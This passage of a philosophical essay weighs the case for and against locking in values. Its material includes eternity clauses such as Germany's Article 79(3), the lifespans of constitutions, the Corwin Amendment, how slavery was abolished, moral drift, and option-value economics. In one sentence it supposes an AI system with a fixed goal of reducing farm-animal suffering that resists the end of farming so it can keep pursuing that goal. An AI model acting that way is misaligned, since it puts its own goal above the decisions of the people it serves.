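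But silence counts as assent only if objecting could make a difference. Thomas Paine made this point a year later in *The Rights of Man*, replying to Edmund Burke, who had quoted the English Parliament's promise after the revolution of 1688 to submit itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine called "governing beyond the grave" the most ridiculous and insolent of tyrannies. He accepted that old laws can bind the living. Such a law remains in force "not because it cannot be repealed, but because it is not repealed", and leaving it in place passes for consent. A clause declared unrepealable rules out that consent and is therefore, Paine argued, void.

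Madison's defence therefore applies to a constitution that people could amend, but not to an eternity clause. Many constitutions fall between the two. If an amendment needs the approval of three-quarters of the states, a large majority may want it for decades without getting it, so their failure to amend is poor evidence that they consent. Jefferson's list of obstacles applies here, although it supports an easier amendment procedure rather than an expiry date.

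### What Germany placed beyond amendment

The German Basic Law of 1949 contains the best-known eternity clause. Two-thirds majorities in both chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, can amend most of the text, but Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the federation into *Länder* (states), their participation in principle in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity and makes the basic rights bind every branch of the state. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state, derives all public authority from the people and subjects that authority to law. The clause does not name the articles between these two, so it does not directly protect most of the individual rights listed there.

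The drafters had the end of the Weimar Republic in mind. Its 1919 constitution set no limits on what a two-thirds majority could change. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted by 444 to 94 for the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The vote was hardly free, since storm troopers stood in the building and the Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding, but the government could claim to have followed the amendment procedure. The drafters knew that no clause could stop a determined dictator, but they wanted to make sure that the next one could not claim to be acting legally. They protected the Länder partly because the Western Allies had insisted on a federal state.

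Parliament can change more than the clause's wording suggests. In 1970 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld an amendment that replaced judicial review of some secret surveillance with review by bodies that parliament appointed. The majority held, with three judges dissenting, that Article 79(3) stops parliament from abandoning the protected principles but not from modifying them for good reasons.

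Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it protects, so parliament might try to repeal it first and then amend whatever it liked. Most German constitutional lawyers reject this manoeuvre, which would make the clause pointless. Article 146 offers a more promising way to remove the clause lawfully, since under it the Basic Law will cease to apply when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Some lawyers think a new constitution could therefore drop anything, including federalism. Others think the limits in Article 79(3) still apply to any change made under Article 146. In its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the court held that only the people, through a decision under Article 146, could give up Germany's sovereign statehood to join a European federal state. It left open whether the universal principles of dignity, freedom and equality would bind the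 people even then.

Paine's objection has little force if the clause limits only parliament, as the more permissive reading holds. On the stricter reading, the clause binds the people too, so a generation that wanted a unitary state could get it only by breaking the law.

### How long constitutions have lasted

Generations that wanted to break with their constitutions have often done so. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced the constitutional history of independent states other than the United Kingdom from 1789 to 2006. They counted a document as a constitution if its text identified it as one or as the highest law, or if it changed the basic pattern of authority by setting up or suspending a legislature or executive. They classed a change as an amendment if it followed the existing amendment procedure, and as a replacement if it did not. The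 US Constitution counts as a replacement for the Articles of Confederation because its framers ignored the amendment procedure in the Articles.

This gave them 792 constitutional systems. Governments had replaced 518 of these and formally suspended 82, and 192 were still in force. Averaging only the completed lifespans would make constitutions look shorter-lived than they are, because it would leave out those still in force, whose final lifespans are unknown. Researchers usually correct for this with a survival model, which estimates the risk that a constitution ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. Elkins and colleagues used one to estimate that more than half of all constitutions will end before they are 20 years old. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years. Jefferson's figure was also 19 years, but the match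 is a coincidence because he based his on the deaths of voters.

Constitutions' lifespans vary widely by region. University of Illinois' *well constituted constitutions* (2007) reports early averages from the same project of about 10 years for African constitutions and 12.4 for Latin American ones. Jones later found a mean of 43 years for 95 constitutions in western Europe and North America. Only 14 of some 900 national constitutions have lasted 100 years, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014).

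According to the theory behind the 2007 paper, the main danger to a constitution comes from leaders who want more power than it allows. Brazil's 1934 constitution barred Getúlio Vargas from re-election, and in 1937 he declared it void and issued another that suited him better. Wars and other crises make such breaks more likely. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer when their adoption was widely seen as legitimate and when they are easy to amend, perhaps because a leader who can adapt the rules has less need to discard them. If so, a ban on amendment may shorten a constitution's life.

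These figures do not measure how often power changes hands. The Dominican Republic had written 29 constitutions since 1844, most of them under authoritarian governments, while Chile's 1980 constitution, which General Pinochet commissioned, outlived his dictatorship. But the figures do show that unamendable rules have so far depended on each generation's willingness to obey them. If artificial intelligence enforced a constitution, as MacAskill imagines, its rules might not depend on that willingness.

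### The argument from domination

Philosophers in the republican tradition, notably Philip Pettit, hold that one person *dominates* another by having a power to interfere in their life that they do not control. A slave whose kind master never gives an order still lives at the master's mercy. This idea can turn Paine's indignation into an argument:

1. One party dominates another if it can decide important matters for them and they have no way to contest or control what it decides, however well it decides.
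2. People who make a rule unamendable decide a matter for everyone who will ever live under it.
3. Later people cannot vote those lawmakers out, bargain with them or ask them to think again.
4. No generation has a greater right than any other to decide the affairs of those living under its laws.
5. The lawmakers therefore dominate later people, and wrong them, even if the rule is good.

The third premise is hard to defend. A slave has to worry about what his master will do tomorrow, but dead founders can no longer interfere with anyone, so it seems odd to say that they dominate the living. The argument works better against whoever enforces the rule now. Judges, soldiers or machines that refuse to let the living change a law do have power over them, and the living cannot argue with the justification that the founders ordered it. The founders' own wrong is then the one Paine described, claiming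 an authority that nobody had given them.

C. S. Lewis extended the complaint from laws to minds in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He imagined a generation that learns to give its descendants whatever values it likes. He called the few people who would do this the *conditioners*. He thought everyone born after them would be weaker, even with better machines, because the conditioners would have decided in advance how later generations would use those machines. Lewis knew that parents and teachers have always shaped the young, but traditional teachers handed on standards that they believed applied to themselves as well. The conditioners would treat no standard as binding on themselves and would choose which ones to produce in others.

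In a 2024 essay on Lewis's book, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes the scenario seriously because advanced AI might give some people this kind of power. He notes that even if the whole world chose the future's values democratically, the voters would be a tiny number compared with the people affected. But he denies that shaping future values must be tyranny. He imagines that he can create either Alice, who wants to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Whoever he creates will receive a machine that can produce either paperclips or joy. He creates Bob because he knows that Bob will choose joy. Bob can still think for as long as he wants, and nobody has put a device in his brain to punish thoughts of paperclips. Carlsmith concludes that Bob is as free as anyone else, since everyone's values have causes they did not choose.

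This seems right about Bob, who gets what he wants, but it doesn't help defend an eternity clause, which stops people from doing something they may want to do. Carlsmith also allows that designing people can be tyrannical, and gives the example of a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime, who would never ask for an amendment. A defender of the complaint needs some way to distinguish this dictator from an ordinary parent.

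### Every generation shapes the next

One reply to the complaint is that no generation can avoid shaping the next. Children inherit a language, a road network, a climate and a set of habits from people they could not consult. Taken literally, Lewis's argument would make parents and teachers tyrants. Carlsmith observes that asking a small child for permission does not help, because the child does not yet have settled values on which to base an answer. People also cannot escape responsibility by standing back, because natural forces and less scrupulous people will then shape the future instead.

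All this defeats the claim that earlier people should have no influence, but the complaint is about *control that later people cannot revise*. If my grandparents build a house and leave it to me, they influence how I live. If they also arrange for armed guards to stop me from ever moving a wall, they exercise that kind of control, and the fact that they had to build the house somewhere does not excuse it.

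The same distinction separates parents from the dictator. Good parents teach their children what they think is right and how to question it, and expect the children to end up disagreeing about some things. The dictator designs people so that they will never question him. The complaint against him depends on whether he left them able to examine and reject what he chose for them, not on how much of their character he chose.

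A generation can also permanently affect its successors without commanding them, for example by driving a species to extinction. The successors may have a serious grievance, but it is about the loss, not about anyone claiming the right to rule them.

### People who exist only because of the lock-in

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) raises the *non-identity problem*. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so anything that affects when couples meet or conceive affects who is born. A constitution alters so many lives that, after a century or two, probably nobody alive would have existed without it. If these people's lives are worth living, the founders have not made any of them worse off. Carlsmith uses this problem against Lewis, arguing that Lewis confuses creating Bob instead of Alice with breaking into Alice's house and altering her mind while she sleeps.

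Parfit thought that using up resources and leaving later people poorer could be a worse choice even if it was worse for nobody in particular. But his reason depends on how good the outcomes are, so it can't support an objection that is meant to hold even when the outcome is the best available.

The complaint is still valid for another reason. In an example from the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a couple accept money to conceive a child who will become a rich man's slave. The slave's life is worth living, and without the contract he would never have been born. He can still object to being owned without wishing that the contract had never existed, because he wants to be released, and releasing him now would not undo his birth. In the same way, people who live under an unamendable rule can ask its enforcers to let them vote on it, and their existence does not depend on the answer. Parfit responded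 to appeals of this kind by saying that people who are glad to be alive might waive their rights. Some might, but others could be just as glad to be alive and refuse.

The non-identity problem is a stronger objection to complaints about inherited values. Bob had no earlier values for his creator to override, and he likes the ones he has. The complaint can still apply if his creator made him unable to reconsider those values, though Bob may never complain.

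### Entrenchment that protects later choices

Defenders of eternity clauses often invoke Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. They argue that a nation can likewise bind itself in a calm moment against what it might do in a panic. Jon Elster made this kind of *precommitment* famous in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he came to doubt the comparison, because people who write constitutions often bind others rather than only themselves, including political opponents and generations not yet born. Precommitment can therefore justify binding the founders, but it does not show that later generations have agreed to be bound.

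A better argument starts from Paine's own principle that no generation may decide how later ones are governed. A generation that votes to abolish elections violates this principle, because it makes that decision for everyone after it. A clause that forbids the vote takes away only a power to rule over later people, which nobody had a right to. Anyone who accepts the argument from domination should therefore accept some entrenchment.

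To find out how much, we can ask of each protected rule whether people who dropped it could later restore it by the same means. A country that abolishes free elections or bans opposition parties has no peaceful way to bring them back, whereas one that turns its federation into a unitary state can recreate the states at the next election. This test justifies making the democratic principle in Article 79(3) permanent, but not the division into Länder, unless federalism is needed to prevent a dictatorship. The Nazi regime did abolish the state parliaments, but France and Denmark are unitary states and remain democracies.

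The protection of human dignity has a different justification. A society that legalised torture could ban it again later, but majorities have no right to torture people, so the clause takes no legitimate decision away from them. This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anyone who feels certain enough of their values can claim that no majority has the right to depart from them. In 1861 the US Congress proposed an amendment to shield slavery from later amendments. The reasoning also does not justify changing people's minds by force. Carlsmith points out that even if some values were objectively true, that would not entitle anyone to brainwash others into holding them.

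### Which kinds of lock-in the complaint reaches

The complaint applies even if the founders made the best religion official, chose the best economic system or divided up the planets in the best way, and then made sure that nobody could change their choice. People can disagree about these matters without wronging one another, and a later generation that chose differently could change its mind again. The complaint also applies to a good society whose founders designed their successors to be unmoved by any argument.

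It does not apply to a society whose laws last ten thousand years because each generation considers the alternatives and rejects them, even though an observer could have predicted this and would call it lock-in. It also does not apply to extinction, which settles more than any constitution does, because there would be no later generations for the dead to rule.

As with the guarded border between the two German states, how serious the complaint is depends mainly on whether people want what the rule forbids. If the rule stops millions of people over centuries from changing to an arrangement they want, the wrong is grave even if the existing arrangement is better. Enforcing the rule could still be justified if the alternative were terrible enough, just as people may sometimes break a promise to prevent a disaster. But the founders cannot know how many people will want what they forbid, which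 is a reason to leave open whatever later generations could safely decide for themselves.

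## Slavery, and what an earlier age would have made permanent

We assumed that the founders of the sealed society chose a good constitution, but real founders have often been badly wrong. Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, quotes Aristotle's view that the just way of acquiring slaves is a kind of hunting or war. If Aristotle's contemporaries could have made their values permanent, they would probably have included this view of slavery.

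This suggests an argument against fixing ours:

1. Nearly every earlier society held some moral view that we now find abhorrent.
2. Most of them would have made that view permanent if they could have fixed their values.
3. We have no good reason to think that our own values are free of errors as serious.
4. So if we fix our values now, we will probably make a serious error permanent.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill concludes that people should make as much moral progress as possible before any lock-in, in a passage that *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes. But the argument shows only that permanence would preserve our errors. To prefer an open future, we also have to expect later people to correct more mistakes than they make.

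### The Corwin Amendment

In early 1861 the US Congress tried to protect slavery permanently from federal law. Seven southern states had seceded after Abraham Lincoln's election, and Congress was looking for a concession that might hold the Union together. Thomas Corwin, a Republican congressman, proposed a constitutional amendment that would prevent any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including that of "persons held to labor or service". His text avoided the word "slavery", as the original Constitution had.

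The House of Representatives passed the Corwin Amendment on 28 February 1861 by 133 votes to 65, one more than the necessary two-thirds. The Senate followed by 24 to 12, exactly two-thirds, after a debate that ran into the early hours of 4 March. President Buchanan signed it, although presidents have no formal role in amending the Constitution. Lincoln took office later that day and said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making the protection of slavery in the states "express and irrevocable".

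The amendment then needed approval from three-quarters of the states, or 26 out of 34. Kentucky, Ohio and Rhode Island ratified it in the spring of 1861, Maryland in 1862 and Illinois in 1863. By then it had lost its purpose, because the seceded states had not returned and the war had begun. In 1865 the states ratified a different Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery. Congress had set no deadline for ratifying Corwin's text, so in theory it is still pending. Rhode Island did not withdraw its ratification until June 2026.

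Nobody knows whether the protection would have held. Read plainly, it would have ruled out the amendment of 1865, but some lawyers think a later amendment could have repealed it first. Most German lawyers reject that approach for their own eternity clause. The protection would also have left each state free to abolish slavery within its borders.

The episode supports the second premise, even though Lincoln thought slavery was wrong. The amendment's Republican sponsors wanted to prevent a war. People may therefore entrench an arrangement they already condemn in order to reach a settlement, so even a society with good values could make something terrible permanent. The amendment failed because it didn't secure peace, not because its supporters changed their minds about slavery.

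### Was abolition likely?

Whether we can expect later people to correct our errors depends partly on why people ended slavery. MacAskill argues that its end was not inevitable, and he relies heavily on *Moral Capital* (2006), Christopher Leslie Brown's history of the early British campaign. Many Britons disliked slavery by the 1770s but did nothing about it. According to Brown, the American Revolution turned it into a political issue, and the loss of the colonies made Britons more willing to reform the rest of their empire. He called the origins of the movement "deeply contingent". The historian Wyman-McCarthy points out in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023) that Brown is referring to an unusual moment, whereas MacAskill emphasises what activists chose to do in it.

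Brown is more cautious than some of the people who cite him. 80,000 Hours, introducing an interview with him, suggests that a history in which slavery was still widespread in 2023 "isn't so far-fetched". In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century and that modernisation alone would not have ended it, but he adds that he is not calling abolition unlikely or highly contingent. He thinks that if the campaigner Thomas Clarkson had died of smallpox as a child, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one, and that nobody can know how things would have gone. MacAskill hedges too, and is quoted in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital* as calling abolition "at least arguably" a case of significant contingency.

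Other historians have looked for deeper causes. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Research in the 1970s refuted the claim about profits. British ships carried 52 per cent of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, and both shares were rising. The claim about free-market ideas has lasted better. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral campaigners with what revolutions, wars and payments to slaveowners achieved.

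Abolition seems to have been expensive for Britain, which counts against the view that it simply served British interests. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, estimate that ending its own slave trade and suppressing everyone else's cost Britain 1.78 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 British lives were lost. Naval patrols, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 percentage points. The largest items are the slave trade itself (0.55) and reduced exports to the British West Indies (0.54), so the estimate depends heavily on how much trade Britain would otherwise have kept. (The listed items add up to 1.95, which matches the total only if the 0.17 for reduced exports to West Africa is left out.) For comparison, rich countries' untied development aid averaged 0.23 per cent of national income between 1975 and 1996.

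The campaigners had religious and political motives as well as humanitarian ones. Most of the movement's energy came from Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as one part of a corrupt order that oppressed them too. Many also believed God would punish the whole nation for slavery. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 partly because conservatives found this easier to concede than electoral reform. Still, conviction seems to have kept the policy going. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises a study by Gwee and Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols, which found that ideology was the main reason members supported the patrols.

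All this suggests that abolition was neither a by-product of economic growth nor a fluke. But the claim that abolition was contingent supports the case against lock-in less than people often suppose. If slavery ended only because a rare political moment coincided with a fear of divine punishment, we have less reason to expect an open future to correct our own worst errors, and securing the gains people have already made becomes more important.

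### How drifting values come to look like progress

A more basic weakness of the first premise is that we judge earlier societies by our own values. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, asks us to imagine a culture whose values shift at random along 26 dimensions, such as how much weight it gives to racial equality or sexual purity. People at any later date will endorse whatever values they have ended up with, so they will think their ancestors were further from the truth.

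A simplified version shows how strong the illusion is. Each of the 26 values moves one unit up or down every generation, with equal probability and no limit. After *n* generations, the average squared change in one value is *n*, because the steps are independent and their cross terms average to zero. Summed over all 26 values, it is 26*n*, so the typical distance is √(26*n*). The table lists each generation's distance from the values of generation 100 and from those of generation 0.

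| Generation | Typical distance from generation 100 | Typical distance from generation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | 0 |
| 50 | 36 | 36 |
| 90 | 16 | 48 |
| 100 | 0 | 51 |
| 200 | 51 | 72 |

People in generation 100 look back on a long moral improvement. It even seems to speed up, because the distance between society's values and their own falls by 15 units in the first fifty generations and by 16 in the last ten, although values changed at the same rate throughout. People in generation 0 would have seen the same history as a steady decline. By generation 200, society's values will be as far from generation 100's as generation 0's were.

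If our values are drifting like this, we should expect an open future to become steadily worse by our own standards, and locking in our current values would prevent that. Someone who thinks no values are better than any others won't care about this, but they also can't call slavery an error.

### Evidence against pure drift

Huemer argues that the moral views of different cultures have converged. Over centuries, and in nearly every part of the world, people have become less willing to accept slavery, torture, aggressive war and the exclusion of women from politics. The European murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Huemer thinks these changes reflect a single outlook he calls liberalism, which holds that people are moral equals, that individuals deserve respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. If cultures had drifted randomly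 and independently, they should have moved apart. He thinks the best explanation for the convergence is that people are slowly discovering moral truths.

His evidence is weaker than it looks, because the societies did not change independently. He lists the dates on which 49 countries abolished slavery. If each had been equally likely to keep or end it, independently of the others, the chance that all 49 would end it would be about one in 560 trillion. But if many abolitions trace back to a few, the 49 countries provide only a handful of independent observations. Brown says that no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or pressure, which is too strong, since enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolution. Kaufmann and Pape also attribute about a fifth of the reduction in the Atlantic trade to independent French and American decisions. Schwitzgebel suggests also looking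 for values that societies rarely abandon once adopted. A reader replying to him adds that a random walk with momentum, in which a trend tends to continue once started, would produce long runs in one direction without favouring any direction at the outset.

A common direction may also have a cause unrelated to moral truth. In *Testing Moral Progress*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that people's values change as their societies get richer. Nations that suddenly get richer also shift suddenly towards the values Huemer has in mind, although rich people within a nation do not hold them more than poor people do. Hanson adds that rational learners should not change their minds in a predictable direction. If I know the evidence will make me more opposed to slavery next year, I should be more opposed to it now. This counts against the idea that societies have been learning in an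 ideal way, but not against the idea that they have been learning slowly, held back by self-interest and ignorance. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, also argues that people who deny objective moral truths can explain the trend better than Huemer can.

Buchanan and Powell (2016) argue in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress* that evolution made human morality flexible. People who grow up with signs of threat from other groups become less inclusive in their moral concern, while people who grow up in safety can become more inclusive. Their book *The Evolution of Moral Progress* calls inclusive morality a "luxury good" and warns that its gains can erode if harsh conditions return. Brownstein and Kelly (2019), reviewing the book, stress that a perceived threat is enough, even if it isn't real. On this theory, a politician who invents an enemy could undo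 generations of progress in a prosperous country. We should therefore expect improvement only in an open future where people remain safe and also feel safe.

### Corrections that do not presuppose our values

Some changes look like improvements even if we don't assume that present values are correct. The clearest involve errors of fact. Courts once tortured women to make them confess to witchcraft and name other witches. Someone who wanted to punish only the guilty had reason to stop on learning that there were no witches, without adopting any new values. Brown describes a similar correction about slavery. Its defenders said that the slaves were prisoners from just wars whose captors had spared their lives. By the mid-eighteenth century, critics were treating this as a convenient fiction.

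Changes also deserve more trust when they follow from listening to people whom earlier decisions ignored. A judgement that slavery is tolerable, made without hearing from slaves, leaves out most of the relevant evidence. The British campaign did badly by this standard. Slaves who rebelled made their wishes plain, but Brown observes that the abolitionists took no real interest in what enslaved people wanted for themselves, and that most abolitionists expected them to go on working much as before. Listening to an ignored group can still lead to bad changes, since a group that gains a say may use it to silence others. But if views were only drifting at random, we would have no reason to expect the people harmed by a practice to be the ones who object to it.

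The third kind of correction appeals to reasons that earlier people already accepted. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for slavery, and the British blamed American planters. As Brown says, this would have made no sense unless both sides thought slavery was blameworthy. Abolition therefore brought Britain closer to standards that many Britons of 1770 already held. In the random walk, by contrast, the people of generation 0 would have no reason to welcome the values of generation 100.

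These considerations save much of the first premise, because they let us say that past societies made serious moral errors without simply preferring our own customs. They also suggest that *what* a society fixes matters a great deal. Corwin's amendment would have protected a practice, along with every factual error and inconsistency behind it. A permanent commitment to treat people as equals would have left later generations free to argue about what it required, and might even have helped the abolitionists.

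### Animals and partial reforms

Brown thinks future generations may look back on eating meat much as we look back on slavery. He argues that people know eating meat involves cruelty, but it is simply what they do. Even if he is right, making a modest protection for farmed animals permanent now could block a larger one later.

A permanent settlement might guarantee hens bigger cages and, in exchange, guarantee farmers the right to keep hens in cages. Rules with sincere supporters could also do harm. For example, the Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth holds that no being should have its genetic structure modified in ways that threaten its integrity or healthy functioning. If that rule became permanent, it might prevent people from altering farmed animals to feel less pain. An AI system with the fixed goal of reducing the suffering of farmed animals might even resist the end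 of farming, because it could no longer pursue its goal. An AI that misread its purpose this badly would probably cause worse problems, but ordinary legislators could bring about the first two cases.

British slavery went through a similar stage after the slave trade ended, when reformers tried to make slavery gentler. Caribbean slaveholders refused to cooperate in any meaningful way, and campaigners began to demand gradual and then immediate emancipation. In 1833 Parliament passed an act to end slavery, although most of the freed people had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. If Parliament had made gentler slavery a permanent compromise in the 1820s, it could not have taken these later steps. The remedy is to ban the worst treatment permanently without promising anyone that the rest of the practice may continue, which leaves later reformers free to go further.

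### What an open future could lose

Later people can abandon sound values as well as correct errors, so a record of corrected errors is not enough to show that an open future will improve. Suppose a society has 100 moral convictions of equal importance, and 10 of them are serious errors. Over the next few centuries, an open society corrects 6 of the errors. If it also abandons 5 per cent of its 90 sound convictions, it loses 4.5 and comes out slightly ahead. If it abandons 10 per cent, it loses 9 and ends up worse off than if it had locked in all 100. A society that starts with more errors has more to gain from openness.

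We can learn something from history about how often people correct errors, but much less about how often they abandon sound values, because a society that abandons them rarely sees this as a loss. Some losses are still visible. Slavery had largely disappeared from north-western Europe before Europeans built the Atlantic slave trade, and Napoleon restored slavery in French colonies in 1802, after the revolutionary government had abolished it. Both changes were forced on the people who suffered from them, so we can recognise them as losses without relying only on present opinion.

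The last few centuries therefore give us moderate grounds to expect improvement where people are secure, can discover the facts and have to listen to those they harm, but little reason to expect it from openness alone. Competition between societies could push values in a direction that nobody would endorse. We also can't tell from this history whether the conditions for improvement would last for the thousands or millions of years that a lock-in might cover.

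The argument from past error is most persuasive against fixing all our values at once, because some of them are probably wrong and we do not know which. It is much less persuasive against a permanent ban on slavery. The facts, the testimony of enslaved people and principles that slaveholders themselves professed all support that ban, and it is hard to imagine later people learning anything that would give them a good reason to lift it.

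## Settle the future now, or wait and learn

Later generations lose little from a permanent ban on slavery, because they are unlikely to discover a good reason to lift it. With most other decisions about the future, people who wait can expect to learn something relevant to the choice, but they also risk losing what they already have.

Suppose a society can make its present arrangements permanent today, and that they are worth 60 on some scale. An alternative is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and nobody can yet tell which. A generation from now people will know, and they can then choose permanently between the alternative and the present arrangements. But there is a 10 per cent risk that a disaster in the meantime will destroy everything, leaving a future worth 0.

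For people choosing now, locking in the future worth 60 is as good as adopting the alternative, which has equal chances of being worth 100 or 20 and so is also worth 60 on average. If they wait to learn which it is, they can adopt the alternative if it is worth 100 and keep the 60 if it is worth 20, for an average of 80. Allowing for the 10% risk of disaster, waiting is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72.

Now suppose the society stays open for a generation but nobody is able to choose at the end of it. Chance decides between 100 and 20, so the expected value is only 0.9 × 60 = 54, and a society that expects to drift in this way should lock in the 60 instead. The first society stays open for just as long and runs the same risk, but its expected value is 18 points higher because its people find out which option is better and act on what they find.

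### How much risk and error waiting can bear

If *r* is the total risk of disaster over the whole wait, waiting and choosing well is worth (1 − *r*) × 80, which exceeds 60 as long as *r* is below 25 per cent. The society could wait 28 years before reaching that limit if the risk were 1 per cent a year, and 287 years if it were 0.1 per cent.

People who decide later may also choose badly. Let *q* be the probability that they pick the better option. If the alternative is worth 100, they get 100*q* + 60(1 − *q*) on average. If it is worth 20, they get 60*q* + 20(1 − *q*). The two cases are equally likely, so the overall average is 40 + 40*q*. With a 10 per cent risk of disaster, waiting is worth 36 + 36*q*, which exceeds 60 only if *q* is above two-thirds. People who toss a coin would have a *q* of one half and get 54 on average, the same as a society that drifts.

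The riskier the wait, the better the later deciders have to be:

| Risk of disaster | Value of waiting if people always choose well | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 50% |
| 10% | 72 | 67% |
| 20% | 64 | 88% |
| 25% | 60 | waiting never pays |

We have also assumed that the present arrangements will still be available after a generation, but they may not be, for instance if the coalition that supports them has broken up. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that people who delay sometimes miss their chance to act. If the present arrangements, worth 60, are still available after the wait with probability *w*, waiting is worth 54 + 18*w*, even when people choose perfectly. It beats locking in only if *w* is above one third.

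The spread of possible outcomes also matters. If the alternative were worth either 70 or 50, its average would still be 60, but waiting would be worth only 0.9 × 65 = 58.5, and the society should lock in. More uncertainty about an alternative makes waiting more attractive when people can resolve it before choosing, because they can adopt the alternative if it turns out to be better and keep what they have if it doesn't.

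### Forests and factories

Economists worked out this reasoning in the 1970s for decisions about nature. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied projects that destroy something nobody can restore. Henry's case was a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Analysts who replace an uncertain future value, such as that of the forests, with its average will approve irreversible projects too often, even if they are indifferent to risk, because they ignore the chance to decide later.

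The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost–benefit analysis, illustrates the point with a forest that a planner could keep or clear for farming. If she waits and the forest proves valuable, she will preserve it, because that gives a total of 320 and clearing it gives 140. If it proves to have little value, she will clear it, because that still gives 140 and preserving it gives only 60. Promising today to preserve the forest for ever would also be a mistake, because she would lose the chance to clear it if it turned out to be worth little. The argument therefore counts against early commitment in either direction and does not favour conservation as such.

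Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business. In their example, retold in the EA Forum's *Option value*, a firm can spend $1,600 on a factory that makes one widget a year for ever. A widget sells for $200 now, and from next year it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, building now has an expected profit of $600. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, it loses a year's sales, but its expected profit in today's money is about $773. The firm should therefore delay a project that looks profitable.

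Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways, and confusing them leads to bad advice. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains the difference. The *quasi-option value* of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann is the amount that learning adds to the value of postponing a decision. In our example, postponing is worth 72 with learning and 54 without it, so the quasi-option value is 18. Dixit and Pindyck's *option value* is the amount that being allowed to wait adds to the value of the best plan. The best plan is worth 72 when waiting is allowed and 60 when the choice is now or never, so the option value is 12.

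The 6-point difference is the expected loss from exposing the 60 to a 10 per cent risk. If the risk were 30 per cent, the quasi-option value would still be positive, at 14, but waiting would be worth only 56, so the society should lock in at once. A positive quasi-option value therefore does not show that anyone should wait. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gives the right test for an irreversible investment, which is whether the expected loss from delay exceeds the value of the information it brings. In the original example the loss is 6 and the information is worth 18.

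The size of these values varies a great deal in practice. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, who found that quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. By contrast, in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues estimated that giving up a year's chance to learn accounted for over 75 per cent of what people would pay for some improvements, though they had only 158 respondents. Neither result tells us much about decisions that affect thousands of generations, but the Costa Rican one suggests that people may gain more by thinking harder about what the present options are worth than by waiting for new evidence.

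### When the commitment is partial

A society can also lock in some of its arrangements and leave others open. Economists use the term *irreversibility effect* for the idea that the more people can learn later, the less they should commit now. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, define it more carefully as the claim that people who expect better information should choose a first step at least as close to the most flexible one as people who expect worse information. Arrow, Fisher and Henry had already shown that the effect holds for all-or-nothing choices, but it can fail when people choose how much to commit.

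One apparent exception is a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the prospect of learning the price leads the firm to buy fewer machines. But if workers are of little use without machines, the same prospect can lead it to buy more, so that it can expand if the price turns out to be high. Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect can hold even here, because the firm with the fewest machines is not always the most flexible one. They think real exceptions are rare. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* states that the effect is guaranteed when information is worth more to people who have kept more flexibility.

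Some permanent commitments resemble the machines. If a society permanently protects free elections and a free press, its members can make better use of whatever they learn later, so the prospect of learning can be a reason to make such commitments sooner.

### Why free information never lowers expected value

In the example, learning raises the average from 60 to 80 before we subtract anything for risk. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. Frank Ramsey had proved a special case decades earlier.

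The proof is short. Let *P*(*s*) be the probability of a state of the world *s*, and let *U*(*a*, *s*) be the value of doing *a* in that state. Let *a*\* be the act with the highest expected value on present information. Now suppose the decision-maker first sees some evidence, which will have one of several results *e*. After each result she picks the act that is best given that result. She could still pick *a*\*, so what she picks is at least as good as *a*\* by her new probabilities. Averaging over the possible results gives:

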